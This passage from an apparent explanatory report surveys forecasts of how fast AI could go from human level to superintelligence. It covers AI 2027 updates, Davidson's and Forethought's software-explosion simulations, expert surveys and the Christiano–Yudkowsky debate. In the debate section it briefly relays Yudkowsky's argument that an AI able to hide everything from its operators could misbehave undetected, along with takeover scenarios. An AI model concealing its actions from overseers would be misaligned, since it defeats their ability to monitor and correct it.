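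Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged the problem and introduced a method they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals, so engineers who are 1.5 times as fast with AI would become 2, then 3, then 5 times as fast. The August version also added a delay for training new models, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The 2025 forecast had no such delay, and its median of 1.9 months for the last step is shorter than a typical training run. That forecast assumed that the company would mostly continue training the same AI instead of starting again.

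### How AI 2027 compares with events

The scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 are specific enough to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify, though other ways of averaging gave up to 84 percent. With more data, their estimate rose to about 75 percent by July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

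| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | curve from the 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The last row uses a corrected curve because the originally published graph contained an error. Progress was only 66 percent as fast as that graph showed.

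*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside review posted on a forum in autumn 2025, was more favourable. It found that events were roughly a month behind the scenario, though its author noted that the early predictions were the easiest to verify.

The average can hide the measure that matters most for a takeoff, which is how much AI speeds up research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, this speed-up was only 17 percent of what they had predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the end of 2025 looked much like the scenario's starting point. The forecasters also replied to Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue had been behind the prediction but had since overtaken it.

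Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65 percent figure to revise the dates of the scenario's takeoff, which fills most of 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they estimated that it would last about two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. But human researchers did most of the work in 2025, so progress that year is weak evidence of how fast AI would improve once it did the research itself.

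Whether AI in late 2026 is ahead of or behind the scenario depends on the measure. AI is far behind the scenario's curve on Naam's figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The authors focus on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and they think AI is now ahead of the scenario on that measure.

### The November 2026 revision

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that the company was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. They consider this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 percent, even using Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group.

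All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. So they think it quite possible that AI will get from the first milestone to the second within months.

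They tried several ways to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in Anthropic's share of automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Growth in staff's own estimates of their productivity | mid-2028 |

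These methods are less independent than they look, because they draw heavily on METR's report and other data from Anthropic. The earliest date also comes from the small fraction of simulations in which AI was already speeding up research unusually fast. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. A result to which a model gave such a low probability may mean that the model is wrong, and the group says it couldn't determine why the model had failed.

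Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. The redactions in METR's report make it hard to tell how much the forecasts should move. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, as saying the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

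The revision is mostly about when AI will take over the research. It adds much less evidence about how long the rest of the takeoff would last, because that depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing after people stop contributing. On that question, the group also cites a simple model by Davidson in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if software progress can sustain itself.

### The milestone closest to Einstein level

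In the 2025 forecast, the milestone closest to Einstein level is the superhuman AI researcher, because it equals the best human at a kind of original research. The forecast's median dates put superintelligence nine months later. But to meet the definition, the AI only has to match the best AI researcher at one company, and only in AI research. That person may be far from an Einstein, and the AI might not be able to do important work in physics.

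Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that the best researcher across a thousand or a million Earths might be about ten times as good at choosing experiments as the best one alive today. They loosely equate that person with the superintelligent researcher. Someone as exceptional in AI research as Einstein was in physics would probably fall between the two research milestones.

The AI Futures Model has a broader milestone, *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone is a better match for Einstein level because it covers every field, though matching today's experts is a lower bar than matching Einstein. The model converts ability at AI research into general ability only very roughly, so its date for this milestone is less reliable than its date for the superhuman researcher.

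Neither version covers the full range from an average person to Einstein. The lowest level in the 2025 calculation is the median researcher at a leading AI company, whose work an average person could hardly do. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to match that researcher at most about three months before it became a superhuman coder. Adding the four months from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher gives four to seven months from the company's median researcher to its best.

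## Estimates from simulations of software progress

Forecasters can also use computer simulations based on growth equations to estimate how fast AI will improve. Tom Davidson built the first detailed simulation of this kind for a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published by the funder Open Philanthropy. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

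Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. A task counts once companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. The three years therefore cover the approach to human-level AI. He made a separate, much rougher estimate of what happens afterwards.

### Davidson's model of 2023

The model divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every cognitive task than one that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Differences in brain size between people suggested a factor of about 100, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about 100,000.

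His estimate of the time changed as he added detail:

| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automating research and other work | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

AI help more than halves the time, because in this model automating half of all tasks already multiplies output by two to eight. The median time in the simulations is shorter than the best guess, partly because the distance in a typical simulation was a factor of about 2,000 instead of 10,000. In the middle 80 percent of simulations, the passage took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

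The figure of 8 years in the first row is based on effective compute growing about threefold a year. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate the same calculation gives 4 years.

For the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, Davidson's estimate was "probably less than a year". Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's later blog, quotes a version that gives 1 to 12 months, along with an example of the reasoning:

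1. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years.
2. By the time AI reaches human level, the easy discoveries are gone and a doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.
3. A company that has just trained such an AI could run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of the same chips.
4. Those copies could do the work in about two weeks. The example allows a month.

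The company can run so many copies only because the example assumes that training takes an enormous amount of compute. If training took a ten-thousandth as much, and each copy still needed the same compute to run, the company could run only 10,000 copies and the doubling would take 400 years. Davidson lists low training requirements among the reasons he could be wrong, along with slow experiments and training runs that last months.

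### The 2025 simulation and its inputs

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, studies what happens after AI takes over AI research. At the start, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much research labour. Its compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

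The simulation uses Jones's equation with a limit on how good software can get. It needs four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

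The estimate of the initial speed-up comes mostly from the same kinds of survey answers that Kokotajlo and Lifland used, so the two forecasts are not independent. Different methods gave speed-ups of 10, 15, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

For *r*, they start from a historical estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times:

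| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate, before any adjustment | 1.4 |
| Efficient training makes AI more able as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

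The final value of *r* is close to the initial one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the first adjustment, the others would lower *r* to 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

The least certain input is how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden compare an AI trained with $10^{28}$ calculations to a person, whose brain performs roughly $10^{24}$ while learning over a lifetime. By this comparison, AI training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and they allow for anything from 100 to a million times.

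They then list seven ways to improve on human learning. A brain sees very little data for its size, and correcting this might give a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better-quality data might give 3 to 300 times, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm 3 to 30 times. Multiplying all seven gains gives a total between $10^4$ and $10^{14}$. They lower the upper end to $10^{10}$ because $10^{14}$ seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

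The last input, *p*, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and waiting for compute. At its median value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23 percent faster. Forethought knows of no good evidence for how much duplication there is.

### How the simulation runs

The program repeats a short loop:

1. Set the first doubling time of software. Software had recently doubled about every 3 months, so with an initial speed-up of 8 the first doubling takes about 11 days.
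2. Double the software and move the clock forward by the doubling time.
3. Multiply the doubling time by $2^{p(1/r-1)}$. This shortens it if *r* is above 1 and lengthens it if *r* is below 1.
4. Lower *r* by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limit.
5. Go back to step 2.

"Software" here includes every improvement that doesn't come from more compute. Software doubles when it improves enough to help research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplies half of recent progress. Since software doubles four times a year, a year of overall progress is equivalent to eight software doublings.

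With every input at its median, progress accelerates for less than five months. The doubling time falls from 11 days to just under 9, then starts to rise because *r* has dropped below 1. The first year brings about 4.4 years of progress, compared with 4 years if software had kept improving at a constant 8 times its old pace. In this case, AI's improvements feeding back into research therefore add little to the gain from the initial speed-up.

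### The results and what moves them

Davidson and Houlden ran the loop many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance it fits into a year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to about 60 and 20 percent and say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's o3. The simulation gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast*, according to a rough comparison in Forethought.

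The next table shows how many years of progress the loop produces in the first year when one input at a time is set to the end of its range and the others stay at their medians.

| Input that changes | Low value | Median | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Gain from parallel labour, *p* | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

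The returns to research matter most. At an *r* of 3.6, software reaches its limit within the year, while at 0.4 the initial speed-up fades so fast that the first year brings no more progress than a normal one. The size of the initial speed-up matters second most. By October 2026, AI may have been making software research at Anthropic about twice as fast, even though it had not yet taken over the research. If that estimate is right, the bottom of the range for the initial speed-up at a fully automated company looks too low.

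Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain models hardly changed the results. Letting AI take over the research gradually over five years raised the chance of ten years of progress happening in one year from 18 to 32 percent. They think the increase came from the higher values they used in that version for *r* and the distance to the limits.

Some of the simulation's assumptions make the explosion look smaller than it might be, especially the fixed supply of compute, since companies would probably keep adding chips. Others make it look larger, such as the assumption that extra labour can make up for scarce compute without limit.

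### What a millionfold gain would mean

To convert years of progress into a measure of the AI's capability, Forethought treats each year as a tenfold gain in effective compute and uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much such a gain improves capability.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* describes one way a company could use a tenfold gain in effective compute. The company runs 3 times as many copies of the AI, each copy thinks 1.25 times as fast, and each rises 20-fold in rank among human professionals. Moving from the 1,000th best engineer in the world to the 100th best is a tenfold rise in rank. Once an AI is the best, a further tenfold rise means becoming as good as the best person across ten Earths.

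Forethought applies this to a company that starts with 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top expert. The last column of the table shows Forethought's example of a millionfold gain. The middle column shows the same rules applied to a thousandfold gain, which equals three years of progress.

| | Start | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | 30,000 | about 800,000 | 30 million |
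| Thinking speed compared with a person | 30 times | about 60 times | 120 times |
| Lead over the top expert, as a multiple of the top expert's lead over a median one | 0 | 1.3 | about 3 |
| Time needed with median inputs | none | 7 months | 26 months |

The times in the last row come from running the loop with all inputs at their medians and compute fixed. Across the range of initial speed-ups, the millionfold gain takes from seven months to almost nine years. Greenblatt expects faster progress than the medians imply, with roughly a millionfold gain in the first year after full automation.

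On Greenblatt's scale, a millionfold gain raises an AI's rank about 100 million-fold. An AI that started out equal to the best physicist alive would become as good as the best physicist across 100 million Earths, whereas Einstein was at most the best on one Earth over a few centuries. No other published estimate comes as close to measuring how far beyond Einstein AI might get.

Almost all of this is judgment. Greenblatt calls his post more speculative than usual and says the three numbers are only one possible way to divide the gain. The figure of three in the table also depends on assuming that the median technical employee of a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world. The AI's lead would be about four times the gap between median and top if that employee were the 100th best, and about two times the gap if they were the 10,000th best.

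Greenblatt also doubts that rank is the right scale. He prefers standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people vary around an average, and guesses that each tenfold gain adds about 1.2 standard deviations. A millionfold gain would then put the AI about 6 standard deviations above the best people in most research fields. That is a bigger lead than the best person in a profession of two million has over the median member.

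His evidence for this scale is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, did about one standard deviation better on exams written for people. Later reasoning models improved by similar steps in programming and mathematics contests. These results all fall within the human range. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues far above it, and Greenblatt thinks extra ability might bring much smaller benefits there.

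### Whether the mathematics hides the guesses

A reader commenting online on the 2025 paper objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The reader asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits hardly narrow the range. The reader also worried that people would mistake a long paper with simulations and equations for strong evidence.

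Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because he considers each input from several angles. He conceded that the range for the limits of software should probably be much wider, and agreed to drop the word "exactly" from a sentence about how big the explosion would be. But he defended using equations, because readers can see what each assumption implies and try their own. He also argued that the paper does contain evidence on *r* and on how inefficiently AI learns compared with people.

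He tested the reader's point by raising the upper limit on improvements beyond human learning from $10^{10}$ to $10^{16}$. The chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one hardly changed, while the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose by about 10 percentage points. The reader's objection therefore weakens the forecast of a very large explosion much more than the forecast of a moderate one. It still applies to the moderate forecast, because the estimate of the initial speed-up also comes largely from a handful of researchers' guesses.

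### When software gains run out

Once software progress slows, AI could still speed up AI progress by helping to make more and better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further feedback loops. In one, AI does the research at chip companies, and the resulting better chips run better AI. In the other, AI and robots build and run the chip factories, so the number of chips grows too.

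An explosion could depend on software alone, on software and chip research together, or on all three loops:

| Type of explosion | Slowest step in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training a model, months | about 50% | $10^{12}$ |
| Software and chip research | making enough of the new chips, many months | about 75% | $10^{18}$ |
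| Software, chip research and chip production | building factories, years | about 90% | $10^{23}$ |

The chances are very rough and leave out regulation and conflict. They increase down the table because hardware research has historically produced greater returns than software research, and because robots that can build more robots and factories could double their numbers. The last row assumes energy collected on Earth. Capturing all the sun's output would raise the gain to about $10^{32}$.

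The order matters for how long a takeoff lasts. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because that work is entirely digital and AI companies already have the data on it. Chip research depends on specialist knowledge that engineers pass on in person, and chip production needs advanced robots. They describe three plausible courses:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip research together aren't enough for acceleration. Progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as AI-run industry expands.
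- In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down. Chips later bring a second acceleration, which also starts slowly.
- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so the later loops take over without a noticeable pause.

In the bumpy scenario, AI could take a long time to go from somewhat better than the best experts to far better. Suppose software has stalled after its thousandfold gain, and a further thousandfold gain must come from more computing capacity. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, this would take almost six years. If AI halves the doubling time of capacity from seven months to three and a half, it would take about three years. New chips would probably also allow better algorithms, which would shorten the wait.

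Even in the rapid scenario, Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff of minutes or days is very unlikely, because training takes about three months and compute is limited. But they think effective compute could conceivably double every day eventually. The number of fruit flies, and so of fruit fly brains, can double in about that time, although a fly's brain can't run other software as a chip can.

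## What surveyed experts and forecasters expect

Simulations of an AI takeoff get many of their inputs from the opinions of a few researchers. In surveys, large numbers of researchers directly estimate how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it. Their typical estimate is a couple of decades, much longer than in most of the simulations.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences since 2016. It asks them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate how likely it is that machines will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 2 years of that point, and within 30. In an earlier survey, reported in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked a similar question about most professions. The table gives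 the median answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, everyone | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited AI authors only | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |

A smooth curve through the two answers from 2022 reaches 50 percent a little over 20 years after human-level AI. In early 2026, the AI Futures forecasters' medians were one and two years, but they counted from an AI that can do all of a company's coding.

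Müller and Bostrom's survey measured from the point when machines can do most professions as well as a typical human. The AI Impacts survey measured from a later point, when machines already beat human workers at every task and have arguably passed Einstein level. That leaves less progress to make, yet respondents didn't expect it to take less time. Many of them probably didn't think in much detail about how much progress remained.

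The AI Impacts wording covers machines that are vastly cheaper as well as machines that are vastly more capable. Better software has recently cut the price of a fixed level of AI performance about 3.2-fold a year, and better chips have cut it by at least another 1.3-fold. At that rate, a machine slightly cheaper than a human worker becomes a hundred times cheaper in a little over three years. Someone who took the wording literally and expected prices to keep falling should have answered far above 60 percent for 30 years. Most respondents must have ignored the part about cost or expected prices to stop falling.

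AI Impacts also asks about a modern form of Good's argument, which holds that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2016, 29 percent of respondents thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 respondents, and slightly more than half gave the argument at least about an even chance.

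Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) were similarly divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all.

These answers are limited evidence. AI Impacts chose its respondents because they publish on machine learning, and most of that work doesn't address how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. The 2016 and 2022 rounds also took place before AI was much help with research.

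Small changes in a question can also change the answers a lot. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 round, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Yet a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and deploying it probably wouldn't take 69 years. Even when the definition stays the same, different framings of the question shift the median by 10 to 15 years. If wording affects the arrival date this much, the answers about the interval could easily be wrong by a decade.

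### Christiano's test of a slow takeoff

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method that made chatbots follow instructions, proposed a test that doesn't depend on how human-level AI is defined. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and that it would double in eight years before it doubled in two.

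| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years, roughly the recent pace | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although the economy would be growing faster than it ever has. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he reasons that whenever someone can build an impressive machine, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive but still useful one a little earlier. AI somewhat short of superintelligence should therefore transform the economy before superintelligence arrives. British economic output likewise rose along a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution.

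Yudkowsky replied in a long written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His main prediction was that economic growth would stay at about 5 percent a year until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds. He was confident that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, if the machines' later use of the solar system's resources counts as that one-year doubling.

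He accepted that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as large an effect. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, while one that can hide everything can misbehave undetected. Rules could also hold AI back long after it became useful. For example, he said that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little, because design no longer causes the delay.

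Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about what chimpanzees imply for AI. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees have had nowhere near a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano thought this was weak evidence about AI, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas companies will try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky answered that we can still learn something about how minds work from human evolution. He argued that a few genetic changes produced an animal that could master hundreds of new subjects at once, so AI developers could stumble on a similar change.

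Steady progress on one measure can also look sudden on another. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200, also in a single year, transforms society.

### What 2023 to 2026 says about the debate

World output has kept growing at roughly 3 percent a year, so neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling has begun. That fits Yudkowsky's prediction that AI wouldn't noticeably raise growth beforehand, and it doesn't contradict Christiano's, because he didn't specify when the doublings would start.

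AI itself has improved more in the way Christiano expected. Time horizons and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and companies earned tens of billions of dollars from models well short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky has also conceded that AI is taking longer than he expected to get from the level of an ordinary human to that of the best humans. But his argument was about a threshold that AI hasn't reached, and both men would predict smooth progress below it.

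The test is harder for Christiano to pass if superintelligence arrives soon. Suppose output grows 3 percent a year for three years and superintelligence arrives in the fourth. Output would have to grow about 83 percent in that fourth year to double over the four years, and that is nearly a one-year doubling. Christiano could still be right if factories, power supplies and regulation kept the economy from responding for several years. The test measures how quickly AI transforms the economy, which could happen long after AI goes from human level to superintelligence.

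### Christiano's revision in November 2026

According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a 1 in 3 chance even when he was the best-known defender of the view that takeoff would be slow. In a 2023 interview he put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040.

Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano as saying there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if nobody slows development. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling.

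This estimate implies a fast takeoff, because AI would have to take over its own research and then reach superintelligence within the same twelve months. If Christiano gave the first step an even chance of happening within the year, he would have to give the second about a two-thirds chance of happening in the months that remained.

He said two developments in the previous two months had changed his mind: how well AI now did on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report on Anthropic. He took the report to show that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months, despite diminishing returns and limited compute.

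In his second lecture, he claimed that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than there were in the whole previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more compute, but said AI companies are also trying much harder to automate machine learning than mathematics.

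Those differences could matter a lot, because a computer can check a proof without running an experiment, while it may take a large and expensive training run to show that a new training method works. The surge in mathematics is good evidence that AI can go from occasional successes to large numbers of them within months when answers are easy to check, but it is weaker evidence about a field in which much of the work is deciding what to try.

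Christiano expects superintelligence fairly soon even without an intelligence explosion. He said that if progress from 2018 to 2026 is any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. He saw no evidence that progress would slow down within that time. With an intelligence explosion, reaching that point would take one year instead of four.

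None of these figures comes from a calculation that others could check. In the first lecture in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that he had no quantitative model behind his probability of an AI takeover, and that any number was one person's subjective opinion. His probability of superintelligence within a year seems to be the same kind of opinion.

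Christiano's revision and the AI Futures group's revision of the same month are also not independent, because both relied heavily on METR's redacted report about one company. Mowshowitz thinks the report only confirmed what Anthropic's staff and public benchmarks had already indicated, so people who changed their minds because of it should have done so months earlier. He also worries that some forecasters are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

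### A year of progress in five weeks

Chan and 21 colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, make a more explicit forecast in their September 2026 paper. They estimate that progress could be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). What now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

Dong Jing of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn writes that the estimate requires AI to do all of the research and the returns to software research to stay near their historical level. The paper puts that level at about 1.2 to 1.9, based on three areas of AI research.

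The results of the standard growth equation depend heavily on where *r* falls in that range. The table assumes that AI does all the research, λ is 1 and *r* stays constant. It works backwards from a pace that becomes ten times as fast in 18 months.

| *r* | Length of the first doubling of software efficiency | Total gain in efficiency after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.2 months | 1,000,000-fold |
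| 1.9 | 5.6 months | about 130-fold |

At 1.9, the forecast could come true with only a modest initial speedup, since Eth and Davidson thought software efficiency was already doubling every six months or so in 2025. At 1.2, software must become a million times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast, and it may reach its limits first. In the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, those limits ended the acceleration within five months.

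The equation is also close to breaking down by then, since for either value of *r* it reaches infinity only two months after the pace has become ten times as fast. A year's progress couldn't fit into five weeks unless three-month training runs became much shorter or most of the gains needed no new run.

The less extreme part of the forecast is easier to believe. On the same curve, the first 18 months bring just under four years of progress at the starting pace, which would already meet or nearly meet the paper's definition of an intelligence explosion. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* notes that the paper calls some of its evidence indirect and doesn't present an explosion as inevitable.

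The author list shows that prominent scientists take a fast takeoff seriously, including some at the companies that would carry it out. It adds little evidence for the number, because Eth and Davidson both signed the paper and its values of *r* match published estimates for vision and language models. If compute for experiments stays fixed and Ho and Whitfill's correction is right, all of those values drop below 1 and the pace slows.

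### Forecasters' record

Researchers have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 50 years to five.

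Christiano calls this the most obvious way his own predictions went wrong. Even Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

Forecasts in large surveys of researchers have mostly been too late, but people who expected very fast progress have sometimes been too early. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and AI progress in 2025 was only about two thirds as fast as *AI 2027* predicted.

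A wrong forecast of when human-level AI will arrive matters for how fast AI will improve afterward only if the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress itself, as Christiano says he did. A shorter doubling time shortens every later step too. Survey respondents seem to have treated the arrival date and the later pace as separate questions. In both 2016 and 2022, their median estimate of the chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of human-level AI was 10 percent.
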